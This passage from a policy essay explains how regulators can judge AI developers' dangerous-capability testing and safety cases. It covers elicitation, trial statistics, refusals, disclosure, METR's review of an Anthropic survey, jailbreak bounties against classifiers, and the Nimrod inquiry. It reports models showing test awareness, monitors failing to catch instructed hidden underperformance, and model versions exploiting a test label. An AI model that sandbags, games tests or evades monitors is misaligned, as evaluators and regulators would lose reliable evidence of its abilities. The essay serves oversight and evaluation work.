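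A developer can cover the whole grid without writing a chapter on each cell. Heron's developer explained eight blank cells in two sentences, one about access and one about the audit. The other nine might take a page. For that page to be enough, the regulator has to accept short reasons where they suffice and say in advance which cells need real testing. It can also limit the length of the main text and allow the evidence to go in an appendix, as Congress did.

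One weakness of short reasons is that a developer can paste the same one, such as "Existing safeguards make this risk acceptable", into every blank cell. A reviewer can catch this by picking two or three cells and asking for evidence of the decision behind each, such as a test log, a memo or the name of someone who remembers making it.

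## How hard the developer tried to find dangerous capabilities

A developer can assess every threat on a reviewer's list and still test for each one so weakly that it finds nothing. Models rarely show everything they can do at the first request. A model that could break into a network may fail because the tester described the task badly, gave it no way to run code or stopped it after ten minutes. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability.

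A model that breaks into a network during a test can clearly do so, but a model that fails might succeed on another attempt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that test results set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way of knowing whether the model could have done better.

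Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much the result can depend on how hard the testers try. The security firm Irregular gave the model 226 problems in real software and hardware. It solved 86, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used, hardened browser, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are helpers that take on parts of the task. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

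The two teams used different targets, so the comparison is loose. Still, if OpenAI's staff had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure on the browser. They kept testing, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capabilities.

### What changes a score

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. A tester can read the failures, notice that the model misread the task or stopped early, and rewrite the instructions.

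Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and check its own work. It takes time to build but can greatly improve a model's test results. In one early test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws called buffer overflows. Researchers on a later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart report that it then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several.

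The number of attempts also affects the headline figure, because a model that often fails a task may still solve it once in several tries. A developer that wanted a reassuring number would therefore publish the average success rate rather than the number of tasks solved at least once. On ten long hacking exercises that Irregular ran, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average but solved nine of the ten at least once. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% and solved six at least once.

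Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI said it tests for capabilities at the maximum reasoning setting. It tests everyday safety, such as responses about mental health, at the lowest setting, because that covers most use. This split is sensible, but OpenAI was wrong to describe the maximum setting as a way to get an "upper bound" on capabilities. In the Astra card, the company more accurately called its capability results a lower bound.

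#### Refusals

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score low on a test of dangerous capabilities because it declines to answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that usually comes only from doing the work. OpenAI treats 80%, the experts' score, as a warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, below that line, but 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

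Testers can adjust for refusals in more than one way. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio instead left refused questions out of the count. If OpenAI's percentages come from one pass through the 60 questions, Astra got 38 right, refused 16 and got six wrong. SecureBio's method would then give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the line here, but a reviewer needs the raw score, the number of refusals and the method to check that.

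Developers can keep refusals from hiding a model's abilities by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its newest biology tests. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, against a warning line of 0.60. On a test about viruses entering cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, against a warning line of 0.75. These gaps may be noise, or the different training may have slightly changed the model's skill. Either way, testing both versions and taking the higher score is safer than relying on one.

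#### Further training and expert help

A developer can go further and train the model on the dangerous task, using examples that specialists have written. Anyone who stole the model, or downloaded it after the developer released it openly, could do the same. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this method is limited because people can't write examples of a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

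Specialists can also help during the test by steering the model away from dead ends. OpenAI didn't let its experts do this in the browser test because it wanted to know what Astra could do alone. Real hackers would be free to steer the model, so the 41 hours may overstate how long a skilled team with Astra would need.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose Heron breaks into a test network on 2% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will almost certainly see it fail, but a criminal may be able to try 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the criminal has about a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

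How much extra attempts help depends on whether they are independent. If Heron's 2% success rate is an average over 50 networks, it could have a 2% chance on each network, or it could always break into one and never into the other 49. In the first case, 50 attempts per network would get it into about 32 of them, while in the second, extra attempts would add nothing. A regulator needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

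The regulator usually has to work out which success rates a run of failures rules out. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally set this chance to 5% and call the resulting value of p the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of an unbroken run of failures would be less than 5%. The bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is nearly equal to 3/n for more than about 30 trials.

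| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding on each attempt. A hundred failures out of a hundred are much better evidence, but they don't rule out a model that would probably succeed for someone who tried 50 times.

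The same arithmetic applies to a set of tasks. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's hardest category. If those seven are a fair sample, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of challenges that hard.

Repeating a test can't make up for a shortage of tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test built on 21 unpublished experiments, in which the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. If OpenAI scored the answers as right or wrong and the model got 14 right, its accuracy on experiments of this kind could be anywhere from about 45% to 83%, however many times OpenAI repeated the 21 questions.

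### What Appendix 3 of the EU Code requires

Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code requires the tests in a full risk assessment to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. The techniques must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers. The appendix's examples are further training and changes to computing time, rate limits, scaffolding, tools and prompts.

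The Appendix also sets two minimum requirements. Testers must be at least as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario being studied. They must also test the model as customers will use it, including with any tools the developer is planning or considering for it. The managers who restricted Heron's assessment to a chat assistant would not meet the second requirement.

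The Appendix also lists the resources the testing team needs: access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can look for software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower the scores. The team also needs enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

External evaluators should get adequate time and access too. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, 15 weekdays later inclusive. It received updated versions to test a week before the end. The Code's 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, and SecureBio had already used several of its tests on earlier models, so it could reasonably work faster. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that limited testing time had reduced the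 depth of its analysis of whether people could monitor the first Astra's reasoning. It also had not completed its tests of Astra working as an agent.

These standards apply only to the full assessment. Developers also run lighter tests at other points in a model's life, and the Code exempts those from Appendix 3. An official who sees a score should therefore check which kind of test produced it.

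### What developers disclose

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation with the Code's requirements. It found details for three developers and entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max.

| Method | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
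|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and time | Five attempts on long virology questions; flexible limits on output in cyber tests | 12 attempts on hacking challenges; repeated runs in AI research tests | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; runs of 45 minutes or two hours in AI research tests |
| Tools and scaffolding | Code editor and terminal in cyber tests; agent software in weapons tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolding where relevant | Scaffolding in cyber, AI research and deception tests |
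| Prompts | Changed after study of the failures, in weapons tests | Adjusted where relevant | Adjusted in weapons and cyber tests |
| Version without refusals | Yes, in weapons tests | Yes, but in unspecified tests | Not listed |

In its AI research tests, Google DeepMind compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total for each set. This comparison is worth copying because it shows whether, for the same total time, a model gains more from extra attempts or from extra time on each one.

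"Not Mentioned" describes only what the five companies published, and they may have done more. But a reader can't distinguish a company that tested thoroughly and didn't report it from one that only ran a question-and-answer test overnight. A regulator with the power to ask what testing was done should ask when a company hasn't reported it.

OpenAI's disclosure has improved since the GPT-5 card, which the Institute noted didn't specify which tests used which techniques. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives raw and adjusted scores for the biology tests where refusals are a problem, and identifies the tests that used a helpful-only version of the model. For the browser test, it gives the hours, the number of subagents, the tools and the instructions to the human experts. It discloses less about the biology tests, describing the questions, tools and scoring but not the amount of staff time involved.

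In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, an unusually clear example of why it matters which version was tested. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. The safeguards affect test results even outside those areas. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the system card, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on a benchmark of command-line tasks triggered a safety refusal, and an older model finished the task. A test of Fable 5's hacking ability run this way would partly measure the older model.

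### Records a regulator can ask for

The simplest measure of effort is how much staff time, running time and computing power the developer used for each threat. An official can compare these figures with the Code's 20 days or with rival developers' figures to spot a perfunctory assessment. But the figures are easy to inflate, so high ones don't prove that the developer used the time well. A company can run ten thousand attempts with the same poor prompt over a weekend.

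Score curves are harder to pad. A score curve shows how often the model succeeds as the testers give it more time, attempts or output. OpenAI reports one for ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 hacking challenges, plotting Astra's success rate against the amount of text the model produced. Suppose Heron solves 4% of its tasks when given one hour per task, 9% with two hours, 17% with four and 28% with eight. It is still improving when the tests end, so its developer has no grounds to say it found the limit. If the figures were 4%, 6%, 7% and 7%, more time alone would probably help little. Better scaffolding might still raise the score, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, so the official also needs to know which setups the testers tried and abandoned.

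An official can learn why a model failed a test by reading transcripts of its attempts. The model may have refused, run out of time, lost its connection to a tool or simply not known what to do, and only the last is much evidence of inability. In one OpenAI test about how proteins bind to each other, Astra scored 0.0% while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and much weaker model, scored 7.6%. That result is surprising, and an official should want to read the attempts behind it. OpenAI did read transcripts from this test and found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software. It is retiring the test. That flaw would tend to raise scores, so it doesn't explain the zero.

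Well-funded teams also make ordinary mistakes. Nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because staff had set up the test incorrectly.

Under the European Commission's Code, a model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples give a sense of the test but may not reveal every fault. If a broken tool spoiled one attempt in five, five random samples would include no spoiled attempts about a third of the time (0.8^5 is 0.33). Fourteen samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and a surprisingly low score on a test is a good reason to do so.

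Finally, the official should ask which version of the model the testers used. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the safety checks on DNA orders. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Every version with the full production safeguards had also refused throughout. The refusal rate thus varied within three weeks, depending on the configuration. Testers need the version with the fewest safeguards to measure the model's ability, and the version customers will get to measure the safeguards.

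### Safety tests and product benchmarks

Developers advertise new models with benchmark scores and work hard to get good ones. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments. According to noze's blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 63%, and 99% with a new adapter connecting the model to the test.

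A developer can properly use a better test setup for its advertising, but doing so shows that it knows how to get more out of its model. Suppose Heron's launch page features a programming score from eight-hour runs with a full set of tools, while its risk assessment reports a hacking test with one short attempt and no tools. The developer can't blame the difference on ignorance or on the cost of the software, which it has already built. It also benefits from both results, since the high programming score helps sell the product and the low hacking score keeps it below the threshold.

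Comparing a developer's safety tests with its product tests is one of the more useful ways to judge good faith. The standard is the developer's own practice, so the comparison works for companies of any size, and much of the evidence is public. If the product team ran its tests at maximum effort and averaged five trials, as Digital Applied reports for Anthropic's Fable 5, the safety team should have a reason for doing less. Averaging is appropriate for an advertisement because customers want to know how reliable a product is. When a single success would be dangerous, the safety team should also report how often at least one of the five trials succeeded.

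Astra does well on this comparison. OpenAI reports the same 100% score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on browser software, in its advertising and its safety card. For the browser test, OpenAI's experts used the standard version of Codex, the company's commercial coding agent, at a high effort setting.

Some gaps have innocent explanations. Safety staff may have to start testing before the final version of the model is ready, software built for programming may be useless for a virology quiz, and the safety and product teams may never have spoken. An official can ask when the safety team got access to the product team's tools, whether it had asked for them earlier, and what answer it got. A team that never asked was probably careless. If a manager refused the request, or if the weak setups appear only in tests where the model was close to a threshold, it becomes more likely that the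 developer kept the assessment narrow on purpose.

### Models that recognise or underperform in tests

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can on tests, and developers can no longer take that for granted. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the systems that monitor its reasoning usually failed to detect it. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But it does make a low score from such a model weaker evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, even when the developer has tested hard and honestly. A good assessment will describe how the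 developer looked for this problem and allow for what it might have missed.

### Where the effort can stop

Developers can fairly object that elicitation has no natural limit. A critic can always suggest one more prompt, a better tool or another month of testing, so no assessment would be good enough if regulators could reject it just because the developer could have tried harder.

For misuse by people, the Code's requirement to match likely attackers roughly indicates when testing can stop. A team worried about an unskilled teenager can stop much sooner than one worried about a foreign intelligence service. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are secret. They also note that if a model is leaked or released for anyone to download, attackers will have essentially the same access to it as the testers. An open release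 therefore calls for more testing beforehand, especially since the developer can't take the model back.

This stopping point doesn't work for harm that a model causes by acting alone, because there is no human attacker to match. Barnett and Thiergart consider under-elicitation much more worrying here, since the model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. The developer still has to stop somewhere, and it can write down a rule before testing begins, such as doubling the effort until two doublings in a row each raise the score by less than two percentage points. That number is arbitrary, but setting the rule in advance prevents the team from stopping as soon as it likes the result.

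The other objection is that small developers can't test as thoroughly as large ones. A firm with three testers may be unable to afford 64 subagents and days of computing time for every target. It would be unfair for a regulator to call that firm dishonest because OpenAI, with a larger budget, did more.

But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, because a criminal will put as much effort into either if they are equally useful. The European Commission's Code lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the AI Office for support with external evaluations, and one recital favours simplified ways for them to comply where these are proportionate. Its elicitation requirements, however, set no lower standard for small firms.

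A small firm can still test seriously by borrowing public benchmarks and scaffolding, concentrating on the threats where its model is strongest, and putting at least as much work into those as into its own advertising. It can also say where it stopped testing. Suppose all 40 of its attempts failed and it could not afford more. The true success rate could still be as high as 7%, so the firm can report that figure and restrict who may use the model until someone has tested it further.

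## Whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion

Suppose Heron's developer has covered every threat, tested hard for each one, and obtained accurate results. It still has to show that those results support the conclusion that Heron is safe enough to release. An assessment with no false numbers or missing chapters can still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence. Reviewers can often spot this without running any tests, since they mainly need to read the argument closely.

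### How a safety case fits together

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) breaks a safety case's argument into steps, each of which justifies one claim with evidence, smaller claims or both.

Heron's developer might claim that Heron won't enable ordinary criminals to break into corporate networks. Its argument could have four steps.

| Smaller claim | Support the developer offers | What a reviewer can ask |
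|---|---|---|
| Heron never got into the practice network | Logs of 100 attempts | Do the logs match the report, and did any of the tools break? |
| The practice network resembles real ones | A description by the security team | Does it have defences that many companies lack? |
| Criminals would do no better than the testers | A list of the tools and prompts the team tried | Could a criminal spend longer or use better tools? |
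| Heron can't help criminals get in by another route | None; the developer assumes it | Could Heron write the email that tricks an employee into giving up a password? |

Developers often state assumptions in passing, and readers tend to skim over them. In Rushby's aviation example, an engineer might argue that a part is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. That argument works only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation. Rushby finds little difference between an assumption and any other supporting claim, because the argument needs all of them to be true. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence for the important assumptions too.

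For each row, a regulator can ask separately whether the support is true and whether the claim would follow if it were. Checking the logs takes technical skill, but a lawyer without that skill can see that 100 failures on one practice network don't establish much about other networks.

Because a safety case is not a proof, each step leaves some doubt, and the doubts accumulate. If the developer is 90% sure of each of the four smaller claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If the doubts are connected, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. A developer that is "confident" at each step may therefore not be justified in being equally confident in the conclusion. However, the 66% is the chance that this argument holds up, not the chance that Heron is safe, since Heron might be safe for a reason the developer never mentioned.

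### What result would have changed the conclusion

Suppose Heron solves 40% of a set of hacking problems. That score is a warning if the developer had decided beforehand that 30% would be dangerous, but not if it had set the threshold at 60%. If it chose the threshold after seeing the score, the test provides almost no evidence of safety, because the developer could have called any score safe. Reviewers should ask when the developer set each threshold, why it chose that number, and what it did if the model crossed it.

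In its February 2026 report, Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not do the job of an entry-level researcher. The designer of a set of automated research tasks had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out that ability. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above that threshold.

Anthropic still concluded that the model was not close to automating research. Failing to rule out an ability doesn't show that the model has it, so this isn't a contradiction. But the conclusion now needed other support, and there was little. The model scored at or near the top of the scale on most of a second set of research tasks, so those tasks could no longer reveal its limits. Anthropic also estimated that its models were improving at a steady pace, but said it had low confidence in this. The main remaining evidence was a survey of its own staff.

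### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. It reported that none thought so. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, reasoning that if the model could not automate AI research, it probably could not automate weapons or energy research either. It therefore rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low.

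METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, agrees with that rating but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR gave the main claims separate grades for the quality of the reasoning, the clarity of the evidence and whether METR agreed. It called a problem "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it made METR disagree with the overall conclusion. It found several significant problems, mostly in the survey, but no critical ones.

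| Problem with the survey | Why it matters | METR's grade |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% had to give the same answer | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | It had 15 direct answers, not 16 | Significant |
| METR's earlier experiments found that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Sincere answers could still be wrong | Significant |
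| Only 16 people replied | A small group is weak evidence | Minor |
| The survey described itself as a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and one heading mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see" | Staff may have leaned towards the expected answer | Minor |
| Anthropic questioned five people again because their first answers implied more risk | They may have felt pressure to revise, and nobody asked the others to reconsider | Minor |
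| The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the report left out "modest" | Readers would think staff had ruled out more than they had | Minor |

The survey's most serious weakness is that its answers were coarse. If all 16 employees had put the chance of the model meeting the threshold at 45%, the survey would still have been unanimous, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody thought the model would meet it. Sixteen failed attempts at a test would at least put a statistical limit on the model's success rate, but 16 opinions don't, because colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other can all make the same mistake.

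Anthropic explained that the five people it questioned again had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in the "none". METR proposed the more accurate wording that one participant did not answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

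Even a perfect survey would have left gaps between its results and the safety conclusion. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this, for example by comparing models with human experts in several sciences. It also pointed out that AI could be dangerous before it automates research completely. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously, yet an employee could still correctly answer "no" to Anthropic's question about such a model.

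Most of METR's recommendations would take little effort. Anthropic could add a survey answer such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let people write in any percentage. It could also survey more people, report how long they had used the model, and word the questions neutrally. METR also suggested tracking possible earlier warning signs, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

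#### Why METR agreed anyway

METR relied heavily on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and by then the public had been using the model for months without any credible account of it automating a field. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the report's conclusion without this evidence.

A true conclusion can rest on a poor assessment. This is a problem for regulators, because evidence from months of public use is available only after release. An official deciding in February would have had the survey, the crossed threshold and a good deal of guesswork. The later evidence also applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and in November METR judged that Anthropic's August report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

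#### What the miscount reveals about intent

Every fault in the survey's design and reporting makes the model look less capable or the finding look firmer than it was. A regulator should take note of this one-sided pattern, but it doesn't prove bad intent, since employees who sincerely expect a reassuring answer can produce it without noticing.

Anthropic's other conduct points towards an honest mistake. It had already disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, and it published the score that exceeded its own threshold. It also gave METR the survey questions and told METR about the missing answer, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to hide that answer. METR dropped the criticism from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. An honest mistake becomes a much less plausible explanation if a developer refuses to correct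 an error like this after someone points it out.

One limit of this review is that Anthropic could veto its publication, although METR could say publicly that a review was under way. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### An earlier complaint about three developers

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that they published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

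OpenAI's o3 model did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why it thought o3 had not yet reached that point. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

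Some of these conclusions may well have been right. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous. He also described how weak elicitation made some of Meta's hacking tests badly understate a model's abilities. He agreed with Meta that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but thought Meta's reason for believing so was wrong.

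He wanted developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he said "should be easy". OpenAI has since partly done this by giving warning thresholds for several of its biology tests. A reader still needs to know what the company will do when a model crosses one.

### From missing abilities to working safeguards

These reports mostly relied on the claim that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing, which researchers call an inability argument. That claim became harder to defend as models improved. In the summer of 2025, the leading American developers began to say that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, and to argue that safeguards would keep people from using those abilities.

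One of Anthropic's trials helps explain the change. Participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the first group's score, or 70%, which was well within that margin. The company could no longer comfortably rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, and it applied them. Participants with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, so the inability argument was still plausible for that model on this test.

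Doubts about a model's abilities matter less when a developer's safety case relies on safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines such a case and notes that many objections would defeat an argument based only on the model's inability to cause harm, but are less serious when the case rests on other controls. The evidence about those controls then has to be correspondingly good. A reviewer needs to know whether the safeguards stop people who try to get around them, whether they run everywhere the model does, and whether someone could steal the model and run it without them.

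#### Whether the filters work

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that read what users send and what the model produces and block dangerous material. The company pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the classifiers on any question in a dangerous subject. More than 100 hackers a month took part on average, according to the company's February report. The hackers test the classifiers with eight harmful biology questions.

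Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. Suppose a plot needs 30 answers and the filters let through 1% of dangerous requests at random. A plotter with a universal jailbreak would need to send only 30 requests, while one without it would need to send about 3,000, which ought to attract attention.

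The argument therefore depends on the plotter needing prolonged help. Anthropic acknowledged that a plotter might get a full plan in a single session, and said it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations turned out to help much. This is a good account of what would change its mind. A reviewer could also ask who would notice the 3,000 requests, because Anthropic wrote in the same report that it had given less priority to checking conversations after the fact.

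#### Whether the filters are on

The hackers could test the filters only where the filters were running. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

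The February report, written during those eleven months, listed who could use the models without the classifiers: up to 10,000 exemptions for a life sciences company, a product for US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other users. Anthropic had not yet noticed the gap, so the list left out a group about five times as large as the biggest exemption with a stated number. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company later retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

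To find this problem, someone had to list every route by which people reach the model and check that the filters were running on each one. Better results from the hackers would not have revealed it. A regulator reviewing a safeguards argument should ask for that list, along with recent records from each route.

### The Nimrod safety case

The British military learned the danger of unexamined assumptions from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died.

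BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

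Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone already assumes the conclusion, the safety case becomes paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that 40% of the risks had not been properly closed off or mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case's authors handed it over as "completed" during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base had played no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

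The reviewers did little better. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the ministry accepted the work with little challenge, and that neither it nor QinetiQ, a defence technology company, asked intelligent questions. Just counting the open risks would have given an official good reason to send the document back.

METR also relied partly on an uneventful record when it agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6, but in that case the danger would probably have shown up. If Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have done so within a few months and told people about it. A fire on a Nimrod required leaking fuel to reach a hot pipe, so the aircraft could fly for decades without a fire even though the danger was present on every flight. The fleet was also ageing and flying harder than before, and it had already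 had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. A developer that points to the safe record of its earlier models should explain why the harm would have shown up by now, and why the new model is similar enough for the record to apply.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" because too many were written to argue that a system was safe instead of to examine how it might be unsafe. He also wanted them to be shorter and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the equipment. For an AI developer, that would mean involving the engineers who run the filters.

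### Leveson's argument about confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She argues that even for careful authors, the task of making this argument encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to explain away the rest. She recommends that engineers look for ways in which the system is unsafe.

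Regulators can come to share this bias. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), one engineer summarised Leveson's view that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries.

AI developers could easily fall into the same habit. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a team that wants to show its model can't hack and so chooses test tasks that are less likely to bring out the ability. This can happen without anyone on the team intending it, and the written assessment could look identical to one that was deliberately narrowed.

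#### Replies from safety engineers

Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, replied in the same discussion by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. Civil aviation relies less on safety cases, yet its engineers also assess designs that their colleagues hope to see approved. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a related thread, knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in the assessments. Another participant argued that any regulatory regime is vulnerable.

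In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety-case researchers at the University of York, reject some criticisms of the method, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case once the design is finished. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, and they call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Few researchers have studied whether safety cases improve safety, and the existing work relies largely on interviews and accounts of individual projects. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and under what conditions.

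The usual alternative is a detailed list of requirements for the developer. Rushby describes the one for aircraft software, which has 71 objectives for the most critical programs. He could defend it partly by its record, because as of 2015 investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software of the kind it covers. That record took decades to build, on aircraft that changed fairly slowly. AI regulators have no comparable record, and a checklist written for last year's models might leave out the main danger in this year's. Regulators probably need developers to argue that their systems are safe, so Leveson's criticism is most useful as a reason to demand the opposing argument as well.

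### Looking for the case against

In safety engineering, a "defeater" is an objection that could undermine part of a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that a safety case's authors search for defeaters throughout the work and record each one with its answer, much as engineers already log hazards. Outside reviewers are a good defence against bias, but they often arrive late, when the design is hard to change. The paper also describes the countercase, a full argument that the main claim is false.

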